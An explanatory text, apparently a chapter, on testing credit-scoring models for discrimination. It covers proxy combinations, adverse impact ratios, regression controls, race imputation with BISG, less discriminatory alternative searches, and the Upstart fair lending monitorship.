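### Three features that pass

The review is much weaker against combinations. Take two groups of equal size and three yes/no features, each present in 70% of group B and 30% of group A. Within each group, the features are independent of one another. All three occur together in 0.7³, or 34.3%, of group B and in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of group A. The chance that an applicant with all three belongs to group B is therefore

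0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 93%

Any one of the features alone would have predicted group membership with only 70% accuracy. Each has a correlation of 0.4 with group membership, so all three are under a limit of 0.5. A model that marks down applicants with all three features would still mark down 34% of group B and 3% of group A.

Each of these features, when present, raises the log-odds of belonging to group B by the same amount, so even a scorecard that only adds up points can combine them to separate the groups. Ranking applicants by how many of the three features they have gives an AUC of 0.84 for group membership. With eleven such features, guessing that applicants with six or more belong to group B, and that the rest do not, is right 92% of the time.

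Boosted trees can also exploit pairs of features that seem harmless individually. Suppose two features each occur in half of both groups, so neither correlates with group membership. If everyone in group B has both or neither, and everyone in group A has exactly one, the pair identifies the group perfectly, and no test of single variables would reveal this. Real data are rarely so neat, but machine learning picks up interactions between variables automatically, as *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes. Testing every combination by hand is impractical, because forty inputs make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

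A quicker check is to fit a model that predicts the protected trait from all the inputs. Gillis did this with mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which contain more than 40 variables, most of them traditional. She predicted whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90. She also concludes that the ordinary loan variables predict whether a borrower is Black better than postcode areas do. Her printed figures show the opposite (0.79 for the loan variables and 0.86 for the areas), apparently because she swapped them.

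These results show that the information is in the data, but not that a default model uses it. The fitting procedure will reconstruct a trait only to the extent that this improves the prediction. Gillis expects the danger to be greatest for traits that bear directly on future income, such as age or the receipt of public assistance. If race helps only because it stands in for missing data on wealth, adding that data would remove most of the benefit of reconstructing race.

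Gillis simulated a lender's predictions to see how excluding race affects them. She trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on data from 2,000 borrowers that omitted their race, and applied it to another 2,000. The model predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for white ones. When she also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap narrowed but persisted. It narrowed partly because the model had less information to distinguish between any borrowers.

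One weakness of the simulation is that the Boston data record applications rather than defaults. Gillis instead modelled which applications lenders had refused and scaled the result to published default rates. Some of the racial gap in her predicted "defaults" may therefore come from the prejudices of Boston loan officers. Her figures for age and marital status do not have this problem, so they are stronger evidence against reviewing inputs one at a time.

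A model bill by Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo, which Gillis discusses, would also restrict combinations of inputs that correlate highly with a protected trait. A lender that followed this rule strictly might have little left to base its decisions on, because 40 ordinary mortgage variables together predict age and marital status so well.

### When blindness widens the gap

Removing a protected trait can also make a model less accurate for the group that the rule is meant to protect. Gillis gives the example of a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability when minorities face discrimination in admissions. In a made-up version of this example, half of each group is able and defaults 4% of the time, and the other half defaults 12% of the time, so both groups have an overall default rate of 8%. In the majority, 80% of the able and 20% of the others go to college. Discrimination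 halves these rates to 40% and 10% in the minority. The majority supplies 80% of the lender's records.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share who did not attend college | 50% | 75% |
| True default rate, attended | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| True default rate, did not attend | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Race-blind prediction, did not attend | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Average race-blind prediction for the group | 7.8% | 8.9% |

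Not attending college is weaker evidence of low ability in the minority, but the blind model must give it the same weight for everyone, and most of the records come from the majority. With a risk cut-off of 9%, the lender refuses three-quarters of the minority and half of the majority. A model that used race would estimate the risk of minority applicants who did not attend college at 8.8%, and the lender would approve them. It is doubtful that American law would allow such a model, because it treats people differently by race.

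Including a trait does not always help. If the trait has its own relationship with default, a model that uses it may widen the gap. The lender cannot tell from the list of inputs whether the gap will narrow or widen.

Thin or noisy records cause a similar problem even when the inputs mean the same thing for everyone. Caro and colleagues report that American credit files hold less data on racial and ethnic minorities, and that the link between credit scores and later default differs between minority and other applicants. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a 5% risk of default and half have a 15% risk. Files in the first group are detailed enough for the model to tell them apart, but files in the second are so thin that the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. With a cut-off of 8%, the lender approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. If it raises the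 cut-off to 12%, it approves the whole second group, including the half with a 15% risk. This happens even though the predictions match the average default rate in both groups and none of the inputs is wrong.

A strict green list can exclude data that would help here. Gillis notes that FICO scores count mortgage payments but not rent, and that minorities are more likely to rent. A lender restricted to traditional variables cannot consider a tenant's ten years of punctual rent payments. She quotes CFPB figures for one algorithmic lender whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower on approved loans. So a rule intended to exclude proxies may also deny credit to people whom the traditional variables served badly.

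### The wrong target

A review of a model's inputs does not check what the model predicts. Suppose a credit card company trains its model to predict fee income instead of repayment. A customer who pays on time brings in no late fees, while one who pays late four times a year, at $30 each time, brings in $120. A record of late payments would therefore help an applicant under this model, although it would hurt her under a model that predicts default. A review of the inputs would miss this difference because both models use the same approved variables.

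If people in group B pay late more often because their wages arrive irregularly, the second model will select them for the company's most expensive cards. The company may have a high approval rate for group B and still be exploiting its members. A reviewer who looked only at the inputs would have no reason to investigate this. It could violate a discrimination law or only an ethical principle, depending on the terms they got and the country.

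A target can also reflect past human decisions. An employer that trains a model on whom its managers hired in the past will teach it the managers' preferences, even if every input describes a candidate's skills. Gillis's simulated defaults are open to the same objection because she built them from loan refusals.

### Evidence from real loan records

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways a better statistical method can affect groups differently. It can find real relationships that a simpler formula misses, or it can "triangulate" an excluded trait from the other inputs. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. Fuster and colleagues estimated that approvals would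 probably rise in every group, but that average interest rates could go up for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These results count against the idea that a lender can approve a list of inputs once and then change the formula freely, although the models studied are no longer the latest.

More recent figures come from *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), a single-author preprint posted in July that has not been peer reviewed. It uses data on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe; 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The 38 predictors went beyond a narrow green list and included income, debt, past delinquencies, app logins and psychometric test results, but the author states that the models did not use sensitive attributes. To check the outcomes, the author inferred whether applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group from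 the origin of their surnames and their postcode area.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted records | 0.723 | 0.85 |

The last row is perhaps the strongest evidence against the view that clean inputs make a compliant model. Giving past records different weights during training, to even out outcomes between the groups, raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 with almost no loss of accuracy. If the three models had the same inputs, the list of inputs did not determine how the lender treated the group.

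The preprint's numbers are inconsistent. The author reports a large coefficient for the group indicator in the logistic model, then says that no group feature was an input. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predictions, is 0.162, which is worse than the 0.129 a lender would get by predicting 15.2% for everyone. A ratio of 0.67 with the reported gap of 5.7 percentage points implies approval rates of about 12% and 17%. A model that predicts repayment for so few people could be right about a third of applicants at most, yet the author reports an accuracy of 78.5%. Until someone reproduces the work, it is weak evidence for any particular ratio.

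A better defence of clean inputs than pointing out these errors is that such gaps may reflect real differences in risk. In the preprint, the logistic model approved the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often among applicants who did repay. This does not rule out real differences in risk, because perfectly correct scores can produce the same pattern. Suppose 80% of one group has a 5% risk of default and the rest a 20% risk, while the other group is split evenly between the two. A lender with a 10% cut-off approves every applicant with a 5% risk and rejects every applicant with a 20% risk, whichever group they belong to. It therefore approves 80% of the first group and 50% of the second, a ratio of 0.63. Among those who would have repaid, it approves 83% of the first group and 54% of the second.

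The reply works only if the scores are equally accurate for both groups, and the preprint does not measure calibration by group. A lender cannot confirm equal accuracy from a list of inputs, because that requires repayment records split by group. Researchers who used such records to audit an American online lender found that calibration differed between groups.

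## The view that outcomes must be compared across groups

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found those differences in calibration using repayment records for 79,251 personal loans and every input that the lender used to estimate risk. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so they tested a model that they had fitted to the same inputs. Its risk estimates were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers, although it received neither sex nor race. A reviewer with only the list of inputs could not have found either error.

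Defenders of outcome testing argue that the only way to find a disparity between groups is to count the outcomes in each group, since the disparity does not show in any single refusal. Counting works as well on a model with thousands of boosted trees as on a scorecard, and it includes the effects of staff overrides and fixed rules.

American lenders already compare outcomes across groups to some extent. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the non-profit Upturn and academic co-authors, draws on interviews with 35 people involved in fair lending. It reports that financial institutions share a basic level of anti-discrimination practice that other industries largely lack, but that firms test for discrimination in widely different ways. The same decisions can pass one test and fail another.

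### The four-fifths rule

The simplest test is the adverse impact ratio, which was 0.70 for the lender with 10,000 applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the lender fails and would have to approve 120 more people from group B to pass. American federal agencies adopted the rule for hiring in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no such threshold.

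Even in hiring, its official standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job discrimination law, sent the White House a final rule for review that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Some states have moved the other way. Allen and Timko, in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, list California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois as having written disparate impact into state law, in some cases along with the guidelines.

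A lender may want to know its ratio whatever happens to the guidelines. The employment law firm Ogletree points out that adverse impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that data can also help prove intentional discrimination.

The ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of group A and 92% of group B has an approval ratio of 0.94 and passes easily, but it refuses members of group B four times as often as members of group A.

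### Ruling out chance

A ratio of 0.70 would mean little if the lender had only a few applicants. The usual check divides the gap in approval rates by its standard error, the amount by which the gap would typically vary through luck alone:

z = (pA − pB) / √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

Here pA and pB are the two approval rates, nA and nB are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate, 56.4% in the example. The standard error is 0.0124, so z = 0.18 / 0.0124 = 14.5. Analysts commonly call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

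Suppose a small lender has 100 applicants and approves 48 of 80 from group A (60%) and 8 of 20 from group B (40%). The ratio of these rates is 0.67, worse than the large lender's, but z is only 1.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule even though the gap could be due to chance.

That result does not clear the lender either. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. If the small lender's true approval rates were 60% and 42%, it would get a significant result only about 30% of the time. To raise the power to 80%, a common target, the lender would need about 370 applicants in the same proportions.

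Very large samples create the opposite problem. Suppose a lender receives 800,000 applications from group A and 200,000 from group B, and approves 60% of group A's and 59.5% of group B's. The ratio of approval rates is 0.99, yet z is about 4, so the half-point gap is almost certainly real, though not necessarily important. A reviewer needs both figures because z measures how easily chance could explain a gap and the ratio measures its size.

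### Gaps in scores and prices

Approval rates also depend on where the lender puts its cut-off. Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, and the average is 700 in group A and 680 in group B.

| Cut-off | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 0.97 |
| 700 | 50.0% | 34.5% | 0.69 |
| 760 | 11.5% | 5.5% | 0.48 |

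The formula and the applicants are the same in each row, but the lender passes the four-fifths rule with one cut-off and fails it with the other two. A measure that avoids this is the standardised mean difference:

(average score of group B − average score of group A) / standard deviation of scores

It is −20/50, or −0.4, at every cut-off. A lender can calculate it before deciding whom to approve, and can apply it to interest rates or credit limits, which have no approval rate.

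An average can hide differences between groups near the cut-off. If both groups average 700 but the standard deviation is 30 in group A and 70 in group B, the standardised difference is zero. Yet with a cut-off of 660, the lender approves 91% of group A and 72% of group B, a ratio of 0.79.

### Adjusting for risk

None of these figures takes any account of risk. Coots and colleagues, who describe adverse impact ratios as the most common approach to assessing algorithmic lending, object that a low approval rate may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. The standard answer is a regression, which estimates how much of the gap remains between applicants who are alike in other respects:

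approved = β0 + βB × (1 if in group B, otherwise 0) + βX × (risk factors) + error

In the running example, a regression without risk factors gives a βB of −0.18, the raw gap in approval rates. Adding debt to the regression reduces the gap to zero, because the two groups had the same approval rates at each level of debt.

But suppose the lender had divided applicants by address instead of debt. It keeps a list of postcodes it considers risky, where 30% of group A and 66% of group B live, and approves 25% of applicants from those postcodes and 75% of everyone else. The numbers are the same as before, and a regression that controls for the list again gives a βB of zero. If the listed postcodes don't predict default, the list causes the harm, and controlling for it removes that harm from the estimate.

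This problem is especially severe for an automated model that never receives the protected trait. As Coots and colleagues note, a regression that includes everything the model used will correctly show that race or sex has no further effect on the decision, even if the model systematically misjudges one group's risk. A reviewer who adds enough controls can therefore know the result in advance.

Too few controls cause errors as well. The chapter *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, from an online textbook, gives a convenient test because it uses simulated loans to which the author added a surcharge of 0.30 percentage points for one group. That group paid 0.68 points more in interest on average. For prices, the regression splits the raw gap into two parts:

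gap in average rates = βX × (difference in average risk factors) + βB

Differences in risk accounted for 0.39 points, and the unexplained part, βB, was 0.29, very close to the surcharge. But the regression included every factor the author had used to set the rates. Based on the chapter's figures, a reviewer without the borrowers' credit scores would have estimated the surcharge at about 0.44 points. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true surcharge, and Coots and colleagues point out that online lenders may use thousands of proprietary variables.

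The choice of controls for the regression is partly a legal question. According to Coots and colleagues, American courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in lending, and have rejected appeals to "market forces". On that reading, a reviewer could control for debt if it predicts default, but not for how few other lenders an applicant has nearby.

The choice can change the answer greatly. In *Racial Disparities in the Paycheck Protection Program*, Chernenko and Scharfstein (2022) studied 9,980 Florida restaurants during the pandemic. Under the program, the American government guaranteed loans to small businesses and forgave them if the business maintained its employment and certain spending. Almost every restaurant should have qualified, but loans went to 74% of the white-owned restaurants and 48% of the Black-owned ones.

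| Comparison | Shortfall for Black-owned restaurants (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Allowing only for the owner's sex | 25.0 |
| Within the same ZIP code (American postcode) | 19.8 |
| Also allowing for size, age, customer reviews and similar features | 9.8 |

Discrimination may also explain part of the gap beyond the 9.8 points. Restaurants in areas with fewer bank branches got fewer loans, and Black-owned restaurants were in areas with about 44% fewer branches per person. If banks had avoided those areas because of who lived there, controlling for location would hide some of the harm. The number of customer reviews is also a poor measure of whether a restaurant qualified for a loan.

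The remaining gap does not prove bias either, since banks may have considered something missing from the data. Chernenko and Scharfstein reply that any such factor would also have to explain why Black-owned restaurants were more likely than others to borrow from non-bank lenders, mostly online ones. They also found that Black-owned restaurants were less likely to get bank loans in counties where white residents who took a test of racial attitudes showed more bias. These two findings make the case for discrimination much stronger than the regression coefficient could alone.

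### Why default rates mislead

One might try to avoid choosing controls by comparing how each group's loans turned out. If a lender holds group B to a stricter standard than group A, the group B applicants it approves should default less often. A higher default rate in group B would then suggest that the lender had been more lenient with that group.

This reasoning fails when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Suppose 1,000 people in each group have a default risk below a lender's cut-off of 10%, and that the lender knows each person's risk exactly:

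| Risk of default | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 200 |
| 6% | 200 | 500 |
| 9% | 100 | 300 |

If the lender approves them all, it applies the same standard to everyone, and 3.5% of group A's borrowers default compared with 6.1% of group B's. Someone comparing these rates would wrongly infer that the lender is more lenient towards group B. Suppose instead that the lender discriminates by refusing the 300 people in group B with a 9% risk, while still lending to the 100 in group A with the same risk. Group B's default rate falls to 4.9%, which is still above group A's 3.5%, so anyone relying on default rates would still conclude that the lender favours group B, even though it is discriminating against them.

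Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A lender's standard affects the people at the margin, who only just pass or fail, whereas a default rate averages over everyone who passed, including many whom any lender would have approved. In the discriminatory case, the riskiest borrowers approved have a 9% risk in group A and a 6% risk in group B, and this difference reveals the double standard. A reviewer could compare borrowers near the cut-off, but there are few of them, and finding them requires a risk score that is accurate for both groups. Coots and colleagues instead compare profits, reasoning that loans priced correctly for risk should earn similar returns in every group.

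### Counting by race without a record of race

All of these tests require the lender to know who belongs to which group. American mortgage lenders have a record of race, although the public mortgage data do not show who later defaulted. Other lenders, and the regulators who examine them, often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address by Bayes' rule:

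P(r | s, z) = P(r | s) × P(z | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(z | r′)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to race r, and P(z | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in area z. The sum runs over every racial group. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group.

In a hypothetical example, 50% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% are of other races. She lives in a ZIP code that is home to 0.04% of the country's Black population, 0.01% of its white population and 0.02% of everyone else. Multiplying each group's surname share by its ZIP code share gives 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020 for Black, 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045 for white and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 for other races. These add up to 0.0255, so the estimated chance that she is Black is 0.020/0.0255, or 78%. If she moved to a ZIP code with 0.005% of the Black population,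 0.02% of the white population and 0.01% of everyone else, the estimate would fall to 21%.

An analyst can label each applicant with the most likely race, or can use the probabilities as weights, so that the woman at the first address counts as 0.78 of a Black applicant. Both methods produce errors, and even random errors distort the result. Suppose a method recognises 60% of group B and mistakes 6% of group A for members of group B. In the running example it would label 1,680 people as group B, 480 of them wrongly. If the errors are unrelated to loan approval, the measured approval rates become 58.3% for group A and 47.1% for group B, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, which is enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

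Errors in the group labels are usually related to who gets a loan, because addresses reflect wealth. If the members of group B that the method misses live in richer areas and have an approval rate of 57%, those it identifies must have a rate of 32% to give the true average of 42%. The measured ratio is then 0.67, which overstates the gap. An analyst who knows only that the labels contain errors cannot tell whether the true gap is larger or smaller than the measured one.

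Chernenko and Scharfstein gave these two problems as reasons for not predicting race from names. They used Florida's voter register, on which people state their own race, but could match the owners of only 11,093 of 21,762 restaurants. Owners who were registered to vote may also have been more aware of the government's loans than other owners.

Several newer studies have measured the size of BISG's errors. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that these errors reduced the measured racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports their figures for the gap as 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with predictions based on images of the applicants. The second figure is a better estimate, but it is still uncertain because predictions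 from images can also be wrong. Greenwald and colleagues also calculate that regulating by self-identified race would increase lending to Black borrowers but shift it towards affluent areas. This suggests that a lender trying to satisfy a BISG-based test would tend to overlook Black applicants in those areas.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods of imputing race on 267,212 pandemic loans whose borrowers had stated their race. They measured racial gaps in the share of borrowers who used an online lender. BISG, its extension to first names and a machine-learning method all got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers wrong. The first-name version also overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40%. Every method that estimated the racial make-up of the borrowers underestimated the share who were Black,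 and the worst estimate was 3% when the true share was 24%.

BIRDiE, a newer method, corrects the estimated gap instead of trying to label people more accurately. It did well in comparisons among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers but worse in those involving Asian borrowers. Its correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race and place are known. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez suspect that this assumption fails for Asian borrowers because their surnames indicate their country of origin.

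These results may not carry over directly to a lender's files. The loan records contained business addresses, not home addresses, and most of the methods gave each person a single label instead of using the probabilities. Chernenko and Scharfstein also report that 83% of borrowers in the loan programme did not state their race, and those who did may be unusual. Still, a lender that relies on a single method has little basis for trusting a small gap, or even its direction. Coots and colleagues got qualitatively similar results with weights and with single labels, which suggests that the choice between the two made little difference in their analysis but does not rule out errors that affect both.

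Sandy and colleagues relate the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina to the racial make-up of their ZIP codes, without using labels for individuals' race. They use the make-up of mortgage applicants as well as census figures because the people who seek credit in an area may differ from its residents. The court in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980) was not persuaded by a simple version of this approach, in which the plaintiff plotted the acceptance rate for credit applications against the non-white share of each ZIP code in Atlanta. Even in an area with a low acceptance rate and many Black residents, the lender may have turned away mostly white applicants.

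### Small groups and combined traits

A lender with 10,000 applicants may have only 100 from a particular group. If it approves 60% of everyone else, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in approval rates only if the true gap were at least about 14 percentage points. Researchers often respond by merging small groups. Chernenko and Scharfstein placed American Indians in an "other" category with people of several races, as did Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez. If a lender did the same, the results for the merged category might look normal even if it treated American Indians badly.

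Tests of calibration need even more data because they divide each group again by score. In the simulated loans of *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, the lowest-risk tenth of borrowers contained 311 people from one group and 49 from the other. In the first group 8.0% defaulted, and in the second three people (6.1%) did, so one more default in the second group would have reversed the comparison.

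People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants of each kind and approves them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Group B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Both groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The lender passes separate tests by race and by sex, with ratios of 1.00 on both. But women in group B are approved at only 0.71 times the rate of women in group A. Coots and colleagues checked combinations of race and gender, using nearly 80,000 loans, and found that their overall pattern held.

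Testing every combination also raises the risk of false alarms. Five racial categories, two sexes and two age bands make 20 subgroups, or 19 comparisons with a reference group. At the usual 5% significance level, a lender that treats everyone alike should expect about one false alarm. The lender can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, but that makes real gaps harder to detect in subgroups that are already small. Pooling several years of applications would help if the lender had not changed its model during that time.

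### Applicants who leave no outcome

Comparisons of repayment leave out the applicants the lender refused, and so do the records used to build the model. Coots and colleagues had a second dataset of 125,345 applications, including refused ones, but it could not show how the refused applicants would have repaid.

The missing repayment data can leave a group's default rate very uncertain. In the running example, the lender approved 840 of the 2,000 applicants from group B. Suppose 42 of them defaulted. If the lender had approved everyone, the group's default rate would have been between 2.1%, if all 1,160 refused applicants had repaid, and 60.1%, if none had. Choosing a figure within this range requires an assumption about the refused applicants.

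A lender can get some of the missing evidence by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If the lender earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,400 on each default, as in the earlier example, 100 such loans with a true default rate of 15% would cost it about $30,000. From those loans, the lender could estimate the default rate only to within about seven percentage points.

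Approval rates leave out people who never apply. *Applications or Approvals* (Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey of small businesses to examine the same pandemic loan programme. Black-owned firms were 8.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan than observably similar white-owned firms. About 55% of this difference arose because fewer Black-owned firms applied, and a comparison of approval rates would have missed that share.

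A lender can even improve its adverse impact ratio by discouraging people from applying. If 500 of the 1,160 people in group B whom the lender would have refused never applied, it would approve 840 of the remaining 1,500 applicants, or 56%. Its ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.93 without any more loans to group B. American rules prohibit lenders from discouraging applicants on a protected ground, but the CFPB rule that took effect in July 2026 narrowed this prohibition to focus on statements of intent to discriminate, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). To detect the effect, a reviewer would have to compare the lender's applicants with the people in its market who could have applied.

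## The view that lenders must look for a less discriminatory model

Comparing outcomes can show that a lender approves 60% of one group and 42% of another, but not whether the lender could have avoided the gap. Some lawyers, computer scientists and consumer groups hold that the lender must find out by searching for a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap. If such a model exists and the lender does not use it, they consider the avoidable gap to be the violation.

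### Equally accurate models that approve different people

The view depends on model multiplicity, the fact that many models can predict equally well overall while disagreeing about particular people. Suppose the lender with 10,000 applicants refuses 1,000 people who have short credit histories but use little of their available credit. It approves another 1,000 who have long histories but are close to their credit limits. People of both kinds default 10% of the time. A second model, which gives more weight to card use and less to length of history, would swap the two sets of people and leave every other decision unchanged:

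| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, low card use | 700 | 300 |
| Long history, high card use | 900 | 100 |
| Approved by the first model | 4,800 (60%) | 840 (42%) |
| Approved by the second model | 4,600 (57.5%) | 1,040 (52%) |

The second model produces as many approvals and defaults as the first, but its adverse impact ratio is 0.90 instead of 0.70. A fitting procedure that measures only accuracy does not favor it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that the choice between such models may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that starts the procedure's random steps.

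American disparate impact cases have three steps. The applicant shows that a model has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, the lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, and the applicant can then present an alternative that meets the same need with a less disproportionate effect. Laufer and colleagues treat such an alternative as evidence that the lender refused the applicant needlessly. This argument does not require settling how much of the gap between groups reflects real differences in risk. If two models predict default equally well, those differences cannot justify choosing the one with the larger gap.

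In court, the applicant has to produce a less discriminatory alternative, even though the lender has the data, the model and the staff. People who hold this view therefore want lenders to search for one before they use a model. Consumer Reports' *Consumer groups call on CFPB to protect consumers from discriminatory algorithms* describes a letter asking the CFPB to declare that lenders must look for alternatives and adopt them when a model produces biased outcomes. The groups argued that machine learning has made it much quicker to find comparable models. The CFPB took the opposite position in its July 2026 rule, and it is disputed whether American law still requires a search.

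### Four ways to search

The simplest method is to drop one input at a time. The developer refits the model without one input, records the change in AUC and in the adverse impact ratio, puts the input back and tries the next. If removing length of credit history lowers AUC by 0.001 and raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.74, the lender can probably do without that input. But this method misses inputs that duplicate each other. If postcode and distance to the nearest branch carry much the same information, dropping either one changes little because the model still has the other.

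Developers can also generate many candidate models by varying the inputs, the settings, the random seed or the sample of past loans. They discard the candidates that fall below a floor for accuracy and keep the one with the smallest gap, but that gap may look small partly by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true ratio of 0.70, and sampling error moves each measured ratio independently, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of them will then appear to have a ratio of about 0.75. To avoid being misled in this way, developers fit the models on one set of loans, choose among them on a second and measure the chosen model on a third.

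A third method adds a fairness term to the objective, so that the procedure maximises

Σ [ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ] − λ × |average p in group A − average p in group B|

With λ at zero, this is ordinary logistic regression. Raising λ narrows the gap but can reduce accuracy. The developer still has to check approvals at the cut-off, because the added term compares only averages. Adversarial debiasing has a similar aim, but uses a second model to detect disparities in the first model's predictions and feed back corrections.

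*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas and colleagues, 2019) proposed algorithms that return a model only if it passes a test of a stated constraint. The user chooses the constraint, such as a ratio between two groups' approval rates of at least 0.80, and the highest acceptable chance of breaking it, such as 5%. The algorithm fits a candidate model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Suppose the test data contain 2,000 people from group A and 500 from group B, and the candidate approves 60% and 50% of them. The measured ratio is 0.83, but its lower 95% confidence bound is 0.77, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. With ten times as many people and the same approval rates, the bound would be 0.81 and the candidate would pass. The guarantee covers only the constraint the user specified, and only applicants who resemble those in the data.

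### How the tolerance decides the verdict

Alternatives seldom match the original model's accuracy exactly, so the lender needs a tolerance, the largest loss of accuracy it will accept. Suppose its current model has an AUC of 0.780 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. With a tolerance of 1%, an alternative would need an AUC of at least 0.7722.

| Candidate | AUC | Ratio | 0.5% tolerance | 1% tolerance | 3% tolerance |
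|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.776 | 0.80 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Second | 0.760 | 0.90 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

At 1%, the lender should switch to the first candidate, and keeping its current model would be a violation on this view. At 0.5%, the floor is 0.7761. The first candidate misses it by 0.0001, so the lender may keep its current model, with its ratio of 0.70. At 3%, the second candidate also becomes acceptable, and switching to the first is no longer enough because the second has a smaller gap.

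The choice of accuracy measure also affects which candidates pass. Credit analysts often use the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1 and is zero for random guessing. The current model has a Gini of 0.560 and the first candidate 0.552, a loss of 1.4%. The candidate would therefore fail a 1% tolerance on the Gini, although it passes a 1% tolerance on AUC.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a stricter definition with no tolerance. An alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. The paper's statistical test starts from the hypothesis that no such model exists and rejects it only on strong enough evidence. A lender with few records could therefore pass the test even though an alternative exists.

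### The Upstart monitorship

A dispute over tolerance arose at Upstart, an online lender whose model uses data on applicants' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, feared this could lead to discrimination against communities of colour. In December 2020, they and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The CFPB had also asked Upstart that year to research less discriminatory models, in a letter that set conditions for not taking action against the company.

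The monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race. It did find that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for starting a search. Relman Colfax had made clear in 2021 that such a gap does not by itself demonstrate a violation. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) gives the results of the search, which tried many combinations of inputs and settings. Most candidates lost too much accuracy or failed to improve the ratio. The monitor concentrated on two:

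| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of Upstart's lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The points are units of a confidential measure of error in predicting both default and early repayment. Upstart calculates it by dividing its data into parts, fitting the model on all but one part, testing it on the part left out, and averaging the results after each part has been tested. With five parts, the average had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it put the model into use, so an alternative within 10 points would serve the business as well. Model 2 passed. Model 4 failed, but would have passed if the monitor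 had allowed two standard errors, which it considered harder to defend.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future models instead of recommending Model 2. Upstart accepted nearly everything except the tolerance, on which Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse.

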